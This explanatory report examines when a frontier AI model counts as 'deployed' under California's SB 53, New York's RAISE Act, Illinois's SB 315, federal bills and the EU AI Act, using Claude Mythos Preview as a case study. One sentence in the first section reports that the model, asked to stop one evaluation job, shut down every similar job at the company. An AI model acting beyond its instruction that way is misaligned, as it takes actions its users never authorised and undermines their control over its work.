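# What counts as deploying a frontier AI model, and what must be disclosed about models held back from release

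## What happens to a frontier model between training and release?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models, and they seldom release a new one to the public as soon as training ends. For weeks or months, staff test the model and often use it in their work, and a few selected customers may try it. Laws in the United States and Europe and the companies' published safety policies tie duties to the moment when a developer "deploys" a model, but they define that moment differently.

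The wait between training and release varies a good deal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, the paper cites only three weeks of testing by an outside evaluator, though it notes that OpenAI's own testing may have started earlier.

### Weights, inference and saved versions

Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network does well at the tasks its developer sets. A frontier model has billions of weights or more, stored in a very large file. The file is inactive until someone loads it onto chips, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. Running the model to produce output is called inference.

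Training a frontier model involves inference, which means running the model to produce outputs. In the first phase, pretraining, the network learns from a large body of text and other data. In the second, post-training, the developer shapes it into a usable assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model has to run to make these attempts, so a definition of deployment based on inference alone would cover every model still in training.

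Developers also save copies of the weights during training, known as snapshots or checkpoints. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes several snapshots, plus a "helpful only" version without safeguards. The slower biology trials, in which experts and PhD graduates worked with the model, used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. Anthropic compared the snapshots on automated tests and judged the earlier one close enough in the abilities that mattered. That judgement is probably reasonable, but customers later received a different version from the one used in these trials.

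There is also no clear day on which a frontier model is finished. A developer can resume training at any time, and further training on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning) may take little time. Anthropic's staff worked with early versions of Mythos Preview and ran into a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job that anyone at the company was running. Anthropic adjusted the training at several points with these behaviours in mind, so staff use was part of how the company made the model.

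Developers can also change what users get by adjusting safeguards, without changing the model's weights. For this reason, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which also includes such things as prompts and the databases a model can consult. When Anthropic launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests about subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. It revised one of these safeguards within two days.

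An unreleased model can also shape a released one through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists data generation among the model's heavy uses inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the model's training data included synthetic data from other models but does not name those models.

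### Five states of a trained model

Five plain descriptions cover most of what can happen to a set of weights once they exist.

| State | Who runs the model, and for what |
|---|---|
| Stored | Nobody; the weights sit on disk |
| Tested | Staff or outside assessors, only to measure its abilities and behaviour |
| Used by staff | The developer's own people or automated systems, for real work |
| Shared with selected outsiders | Chosen customers, partners or public bodies, on restricted terms |
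| Released | Customers in general, or the public |

A held-back model is any trained model that its developer has not released, whether or not staff use it. A reserve model is a held-back model that is ready for release but is only stored or tested, not used for any work. It is not obvious whether a reserve model counts as deployed.

A model can be in several of these states at once. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for their daily work while selected companies used it to look for software flaws. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on the same day as Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights with some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. The same weights were thus both released and restricted, and whether "the model" was public depended on whether the term meant the weights or the product built around them.

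Testing and staff use also overlap. Before most employees could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic replayed a week of real coding requests from its own staff through the model to see how it behaved. Anthropic says its checks before staff use still missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only once employees were using the model under monitoring. This complicates any proposal to require full testing before deployment and count staff use as deployment, because some of the best evidence about this model came from staff use.

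Models also move between states in both directions, often without public notice. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026. On the company's *Model deprecations* page, "retired" means that requests to the model fail. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again some day. If researchers inside the company were still running a retired model, customers could not tell it from one that was only in storage.

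### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of a model that its developer held back from release. Anthropic saw signs of unusually strong abilities early in the model's training and, for the first time, required a 24-hour review before wide staff use. Previously, employees could start using a snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. During the review, only a small testing group had access, while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic reports that the first early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026.

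The public first learned of this by accident on 26 March, because Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model, in a publicly searchable data store. When asked, the company confirmed that "early access customers" were already trying the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). According to the draft, training was complete. By then, staff had had some version of the model for 30 days.

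Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April with *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme to let defenders use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The system card came out the same day, six weeks after the February date it gives for the start of staff use.

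A handful of users in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, in a statement carried by Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

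Anthropic also widened authorised access on 2 June, extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June it launched Fable 5 for everyone and offered Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade. The same day it marked Mythos Preview as deprecated, which in Anthropic's usage means that the model still works but customers should move to a newer one. It has set no date for switching the model off.

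On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded by disabling both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available, including the older, restricted Mythos Preview, while Fable 5, the general public's version, was off. Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

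Anthropic still has separate public and restricted versions. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

### Three definitions, three dates

A rule might apply once a model is "deployed", which could mean any use, any outside access, or general release. Mythos Preview's status under each meaning is as follows.

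| Date in 2026 | Event | Any use | Any outside access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff receive an early version | Deployed | Not yet | Not yet |
| 26 March | Anthropic confirms that early customers have access | Deployed | Deployed, since an unknown earlier date | Not yet |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and its partners | Deployed | Deployed | Not yet |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and deprecates Mythos Preview | Deployed | Deployed | Never, unless Fable 5 counts as the same model |

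Even the date in the first row depends on what counts as use. The small testing group had the model before 24 February, and the training process had been running it even longer. Stix and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining internal deployment as making a system *available* for access or use exclusively within the developing organisation. Under that definition, the date would stand even if no employee had used the model that day.

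Outside access is harder to date because Anthropic does not give the day customers first received the model. It states that it deployed the model first within the company and then to a small set of customers, which puts the first customer access between 24 February and 26 March. The model also reached government bodies and other external groups, which received it only for testing, and the forum users, who had no permission to use it. If outside access alone counted as deployment, an intruder could deploy a model that its developer had decided not to release.

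Fable 5's general release can be read as the release of a new model or of Mythos Preview with stronger safeguards. The press leaned towards the second reading. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Fable 5 as a public version of a model that Anthropic had considered too disruptive to release. Anthropic calls it a new large language model, one that without its safeguards scores only modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tests. Anthropic's reading seems better, since the company lists the two models separately and sells them at different prices. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after staff use began, likewise treats Mythos as still not public, and expressly does not count access for partners such as those in Glasswing as public deployment.

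Anthropic also uses "release" loosely. In the system card, it writes that it decided to "release the model to a small number of partners" and, two pages later, that the model "has not been released". Both statements make sense in context, but a regulator would have to define the word before enforcing a rule based on it.

Duties to test a model, report on it to a government and publish its risks all depend on how deployment is defined. If staff use had triggered these duties, Anthropic would have needed its safety case for Mythos Preview by 24 February, when it had a 24-hour review that it later judged had not covered long, autonomous tasks well enough. If outside access had triggered them, the deadline would have fallen in the following month or so, on a date that only the company and its customers could have known. A law that applied only from general release would never have covered Mythos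 Preview, which Anthropic's staff used heavily and which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Such a law might also lengthen the period in which only insiders have the strongest models, which is the main concern in *Beware delaying public deployment*. Legislators have mostly avoided choosing a single trigger, and some newer statutes tie certain duties to deployment and others to use inside the company.

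## When does US law treat a model as deployed?

US law mostly treats a frontier model as deployed once its developer lets someone outside the company use it. That rule comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition, and a bipartisan bill in Congress would apply it nationwide. None of these texts counts use by the developer's own staff as deployment, though each imposes some separate duties related to internal use.

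### California's definition

Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The only exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Both quotations come from the copy of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

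A developer meets this definition by making a model available to one customer, even if the access is private and free and the customer never runs the model. The developer has to be the one who makes it available, so the forum users who got into Claude Mythos Preview without permission did not cause a deployment. Publishing a model's output, or training another model on that output, does not make the model itself available.

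Other parts of the act confirm that staff use falls outside its definition of deployment. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model as separate activities. Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they review risks before deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", and the words "use it extensively internally" would be redundant if deployment included internal use. The act does not define "extensively". The legislative history also supports this reading. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days of the session, legislators narrowed the bill by removing risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Large developers instead send summaries of them to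 the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so parts of the act can apply to it for months before it deploys anything.

### What the developer must publish, and when

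Deployment triggers a transparency report, which the developer must put on its website before or at the same time as it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, has to include:

- its website address and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use

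A large frontier developer, one whose revenue combined with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its safety framework. A system card that includes all this satisfies the requirement.

A smaller developer could fit the basic report on one page without mentioning any safety tests. The large developer's report is more useful, but the act does not prescribe which tests to run or how much detail to give. Developers may also redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable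 and in good faith. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

The definition of deployment includes models that only selected partners will ever use. These models need a transparency report that gives a release date, even though they have no release date in the ordinary sense. The statutory wording, which binds developers, is broader than the Assembly committee's description of the bill as requiring a transparency report "for each released model".

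Developers also have considerable influence over what counts as a substantial modification. The act requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a changed model needs a new report. If a company lifted some safeguards a few months after launch to make a restricted version like Claude Mythos 5, whether it owed a new report would depend heavily on its own criteria.

### Who is a third party?

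SB 53 defines "affiliate" but not "third party", according to Counsel Stack's list of the codified definitions. It is usually obvious anyway whether someone is a third party. The hard cases are people and organisations that are partly inside the developer, or that have more than one reason for using the model.

**Selected business partners.** A company that uses an unreleased model to find flaws in its own software is a third party using the model. So, assuming training took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview in California's sense when it gave its Project Glasswing partners access for that work, even though it never released the model. The exact date of deployment is less clear, because many partners had the model for several weeks before Anthropic published the system card. The exception for evaluation would cover those weeks if Anthropic gave early access mainly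 to learn how the model performed, but if it mainly wanted partners to start repairing software, the report was due earlier.

The act does not settle whose purpose matters in such a case. Its wording ties the purpose to making the model available, which suggests the developer's purpose rather than the customer's. That reading favours developers, since almost any early-access programme produces feedback they can use. The word "primary" should prevent a company from calling a commercial pilot an evaluation merely because it asked the customer for feedback, but outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart.

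**Outside testers.** The exception for evaluating a frontier model clearly covers an assessor who receives the model to measure its abilities or test its safeguards. It would not obviously cover a laboratory that borrowed an unreleased model to grade other models' answers, because the exception is for evaluating the frontier model itself. It would stop applying if testers kept their access after the tests and used the model for their ordinary work.

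**Contractors.** Many contractors work on the model itself, for example by rating its answers for training. The exception covers this work because it includes development. A freelance programmer who uses the model to write the developer's payroll software is a harder case. The programmer is legally separate from the developer but uses the model on its behalf, as an employee would. Treating this as the developer's own use seems more sensible, but the definition doesn't require that reading. The legislature did treat contractors and employees differently elsewhere in the act. The committee's list of amendments includes removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

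The act does not expressly treat a developer and its affiliates, such as a parent company, as one party for deployment, and a parent is normally a separate legal person from its subsidiary. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. It would be natural to treat the whole group as one party, since the act adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's when deciding whether the developer is large. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, affiliates may include major investors. If affiliates are not third parties, a developer could give an unreleased model to a controlling investor with a large business of its own, for any purpose, without publishing anything about it.

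Developers often keep model weights on a cloud company's computers. The company has copies, but it stores and runs them for the developer and has no right to use them for itself, so this should not count as making the model available to the company. But once the company offers the model to its own customers, both it and those customers are third parties with access for use.

The definition has no exemption for **government agencies**. An agency that only tests a model falls under the evaluation exception, but one that uses it for intelligence analysis or network defense does not. SB 53 leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk, which may shorten the risk assessment, but the developer must still publish a report. It could redact the sensitive parts for national security, but even a heavily redacted report would reveal that the model existed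 and that somebody outside the company had it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators reportedly agreed to amend it the following January (Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025)). The first version would have banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The replacement text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

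The amended act copies California's definition of "deploy" and its exception word for word. It also requires the same contents and timing for the transparency report, so a developer can publish one system card for both states. The same cases are hard to classify under both laws, because New York does not define "third party" either. But the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. That office could in principle clear up some of the doubtful cases, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definitions of who and what California's act covers.

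New York also requires a filing before deployment. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. A company whose New York staff use an unreleased model would appear to be operating it there. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but nothing about individual models.

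Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the act requires the same kind of transparency report, with summaries in a machine-readable format, and a disclosure statement like New York's. It is the first state law to make large frontier developers hire independent auditors every year.

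The Illinois definition of "deploy" may be slightly narrower than the others. The engrossed bill, which preceded the signed act, extended the exception to access for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. Because the research has to be about the model, the exception would clearly cover a university group studying how an unreleased model works, but it would not cover biologists using the same model to study proteins.

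The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a safety framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer that deploys a model in 2027 is therefore supposed to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires one. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, since developers will deploy and operate their models in all three states.

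### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most developed federal proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte (R-CA) introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan (D-MA) and four other members. Its definition of "deploy" has two parts. The first repeats California's wording but requires the developer to make the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce", which ties the bill to Congress's constitutional powers. The second excludes access primarily for developing or evaluating the model, so staff use is not deployment under this bill either.

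The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses restricted access more fully than the state laws do. If a developer deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it can send the transparency report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and delay publication until it first deploys the model without those obligations. This would suit cases like the early access for Glasswing partners, and it would solve the problem of a government customer whose purchase is secret. But the bill sets no limit on the delay, so a powerful model could stay in use outside its developer for a long time with no public report.

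The bill would also require all frontier developers, not just large ones, to include their risk assessments in the report. A developer would need a new report after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how it deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The Under Secretary would set the criteria for such modifications. Lifting safeguards for a group of vetted customers looks much more like a substantial modification under this test than under California's, where the developer sets its own criteria.

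The bill leaves internal use out of its definition of deployment, but it would still let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too immediate. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings.

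Such an order could stop staff from using a model that no customer had seen. By default it would also cover modified copies and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it through distillation. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison. Separately, the largest developers would have to retain licensed outside assessors, who would also assess risks from internal use.

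These powers make the definition of deployment less important than it is in the state laws. A developer could not avoid an emergency order by keeping its model inside the company, although the Secretary would have to know about the model before restricting it. Keeping the model internal would still let the developer avoid the public transparency report.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of two other relevant Senate proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and it defines deployment by reference to access "outside the custody of the developer". This definition emphasises who holds the system rather than who uses it, which changes some of the hard cases. A contractor working on the developer's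 own machines seems to be an insider. Weights on a rented server are harder to classify because another company physically possesses them. Most customers use frontier models over the internet while the weights stay under the developer's control, so a court would have to read "custody" loosely for the bill to cover ordinary commercial access. A court presumably would, since the bill would otherwise miss most of the market.

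The other was a bill for 45 days of access to models before release, which opponents blocked in the Senate on 29 September 2026. Because the bill counted back from release, it would have treated a model like Mythos Preview, which had outside users but no release date, differently from SB 53. The government does have a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal testers before public release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that the White House set it up by executive order in June 2026.

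### The wider trigger that California rejected

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered use by a developer's own staff. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was titled, did not rely on the word "deploy". Its duties would have applied before a developer used a model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance, and before it made the model available for commercial or public use.

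Before either step, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not go ahead. It had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of the first such use.

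The word "exclusively" made this trigger very sensitive. One engineer using a new model to fix a bug in the company's website would have set it off. So would a research team using the model to write training data for its successor, because the exception covered only training the model itself. For Mythos Preview, the assessment would have been due before staff began using the model daily, whereas SB 53 required a report only once partners had access for purposes other than evaluation.

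The advantage of SB 1047's approach is that a developer could not have delayed its safety work by keeping a model to itself. Its practical weakness is that it would have shut out evidence from staff use, which proved very informative with Mythos Preview. A limited, closely monitored staff trial might have been a reasonable way to evaluate the model, but it was hardly *exclusively* evaluation if the staff were also doing their jobs.

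Newsom's veto of SB 1047 concerned more than this clause. The bill also required developers to build in a way to shut models down, hire auditors, and meet several conditions before training began. SB 53 dropped all of these requirements, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes those that remained as focused on the deployment stage.

### Training data has its own trigger

California law can require a developer to publish one document about a model before it requires another. AB 2013, a California law from 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. They must describe the datasets and their sources in general terms, and state whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material and whether they used synthetic data. The duty applied from 1 January 2026, and it arises again before each new system or substantial modification becomes publicly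 available to Californians. The digest of a later act, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), opens by describing this existing duty.

AB 2013 has no computing threshold, so unlike SB 53 it covers small models as well as frontier ones. But it applies only when a model is available to the public, and access for a few partners is not enough. Anthropic owed a transparency report for Mythos Preview under SB 53 no later than the start of Glasswing, but AB 2013 would not seem to require training-data documentation for a model restricted to selected organisations. It clearly did require that documentation for Fable 5, which was a general release.

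AB 2013 also bears on whether giving a model to a parent company counts as deployment. Its definition of a developer expressly excludes affiliates from "members of the public", but California's legislature did not exclude them from "third party" when it wrote SB 53 a year later. This is some evidence that sharing a model with a parent company is deployment, though the two laws use different terms and a court might not give the comparison much weight.

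### Dates and federal pre-emption

The main texts compare as follows in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What triggers the main duty | Does staff use trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Access for a third party, unless mainly to develop or evaluate the model | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | No |
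| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same, with "researching" added to the exception in the engrossed bill | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Before the House | Same as SB 53, in interstate or foreign commerce | No, but emergency orders could restrict it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal) | Senate bill, not enacted | Access outside the developer's custody | No |
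| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance; commercial or public availability | Yes |
| AB 2013 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public availability to Californians | No |

Congress could override (pre-empt) the state laws, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In the summer of 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower version in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, but left states free to regulate what happens after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the draft would affect the three frontier laws most, but noted that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment.

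The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The clause has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. California might still argue that duties already in force when Congress acted were not "new". AB 2013 would probably survive in any case, since its disclosures about training data do not generally concern catastrophic risk.

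By 9 September 2026 the bill had not moved past its first referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Congress has not enacted it since. The Trump administration prefers a single federal law to separate state rules, and Steptoe notes that the administration threatened in its AI Action Plan to act against states whose laws it considers too burdensome. For now, a developer that gives a first outside customer access to a new frontier model must publish the report California requires, and from 1 January 2027 New York and Illinois will generally require the same report.

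## When do EU and Chinese rules begin to apply to a model?

The EU's AI Act has no single event that starts a developer's duties, whereas under the American statutes they start when a third party gets access to the model. The Act applies the word "deployer" only to someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool. A developer's duties depend on terms from EU product safety law, which assumes that a manufacturer finishes a product and then sells it. Frontier models fit this pattern badly, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that only its developer's staff use. China's main rules are simpler because they cover only services offered to the public.

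### Models, systems and the EU market

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently, and developers can build it into many products. An AI system is a product built around one or more models, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough threshold of 10^23 training operations for a general-purpose model. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The US laws start at 10^26, so the models they cover are well above both thresholds.

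Article 3 defines the three terms that matter most.

| Term | Meaning | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market, Article 3(10) | Supplying something for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Systems and models |
| Placing on the market, Article 3(9) | Making it available on the EU market for the first time | Systems and models |
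| Putting into service, Article 3(11) | Supplying a system for first use, either directly to its user or for the supplier's own use in the EU | Systems only |

Most EU duties on general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. The Commission's examples of placing on the market include offering a model through an API, as a download, in a chatbot, or as a copy on a customer's own computers. General release is not required, so a restricted programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing would place a model on the EU market as soon as one partner in the EU received it for commercial use, but not if partners used it only in the United States.

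A developer can also reach the EU market through a customer outside the EU. If the customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the developer is normally the provider. The customer becomes the provider instead if the developer has excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way".

### The argument that the Act covers staff use

The fullest treatment of staff use is by Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Matteo Pistillo, who also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, considers several routes into the Act and finds one more persuasive than the rest. Suppose a US developer gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent built on an unreleased model. The argument then has four steps:

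1. The agent is an AI system. The definition in Article 3(1) does not depend on whether the users are customers or employees.
2. Giving the agent to the engineers puts it into service, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union".
3. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, should be treated as having placed the model on the market.
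4. The duties on general-purpose models therefore apply, although no customer has used the model.

The second step depends on the word "supply", which the Act does not define. Pistillo takes it to mean making something available, as in other EU product laws. This step looks sound because "for own use" would mean nothing if a company could not supply itself, odd as that sounds.

The second step achieves little on its own, though, because it brings the coding agent under the Act as a system, and the heaviest duties on systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring. The EU has postponed those rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business press. The duties that matter for a frontier model, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, are duties on models, so they apply only if the third step works.

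Pistillo supports the third step by arguing that a model can do very little inside a company until someone connects it to tools, code and data, which makes it part of a system. Almost any serious staff use would therefore involve a system. Kwon and Casper (2026) reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

A more direct argument is to read "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity" as including a developer's use of a model in its own business. Pistillo finds this less convincing because it would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

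All of these routes have geographic limits. If every employee who uses the agent is in California, the developer has not put it into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so the Act might apply if the agent's research results are sent to the Dublin office. But that provision covers systems and does not mention models.

### The arguments against

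Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Lawmakers could have written "putting into service" there too if they had wanted staff use of a model to count. Pistillo suggests that they may have seen no need, since models are used inside systems. Pistillo also argues that leaving out general-purpose models would be perverse, because the Act would then cover staff use of systems built on weaker, specialised models but not of systems built on the most capable ones.

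The legal status of Recital 97 is a further difficulty. A recital is a paragraph in a law's preamble. Judges can use it to interpret the articles, but EU case law does not allow it to override them. Pistillo relies on this rule to reject a broad reading of a different recital, and a developer could use it against Recital 97. A likely and reasonable reply is that Recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means, but a court could still find that the explanation broadens the definition too much.

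The same recital also contains an exception that is more damaging to the argument. The duties on models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception in a footnote but leaves it out of the conclusion, even though it deals with staff use more directly than any of the articles.

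The Commission has in effect adopted the reverse of this exception. Its guidelines list, as an example of placing on the market, the use of a model for internal processes that *are* essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines repeats the point. So the Commission thinks some staff use counts and some does not, and the answer depends on the work:

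- A model that screens job applicants in the EU affects their rights, so this use counts.
- A model that checks the developer's public chatbot for misuse is probably essential to a service.
- A model that only runs experiments towards a future model is probably not essential to any present product.

Programming is harder to classify. Engineers could build the company's products without the newest model, as they did before it existed, which suggests that the model is not essential. But Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A developer that relies on AI this much will find it increasingly difficult to describe its coding model as optional. The guidelines do not define "essential", and the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment.

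The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed specifically for scientific research and development and put into service only for that purpose. A frontier model that also writes emails and product code does not qualify. Under Recital 25, the Act still covers other systems that researchers use.

The meaning of "scientific" is less clear for AI research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small-scale experiments under controlled conditions differently from product development. On this view, training a small model to show how deception can arise would be scientific, while work on using chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo admits the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and basic findings about AI often end up in the next commercial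 model.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo reads it as covering only the period before any use begins, including use by staff. That fits the wording, but applying it requires knowing when testing ends. Staff use of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was also part of its development. Article 3(63) adds to the difficulty by excluding models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 97 narrows this exclusion to models used *solely* for those purposes.

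Pistillo concludes that internal use of an AI system triggers the Act, that a general-purpose model is covered once it is part of such a system, and that the only real exemption is a narrow one for purely scientific work. Pistillo still calls the matter an open question. The conclusion about systems seems right, but the one about models is probably too broad, given the exception for purely internal processes. The Commission's middle position is the best guide for now because the Commission will base its enforcement on it. That position is not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

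### Duties that begin before a model reaches the market

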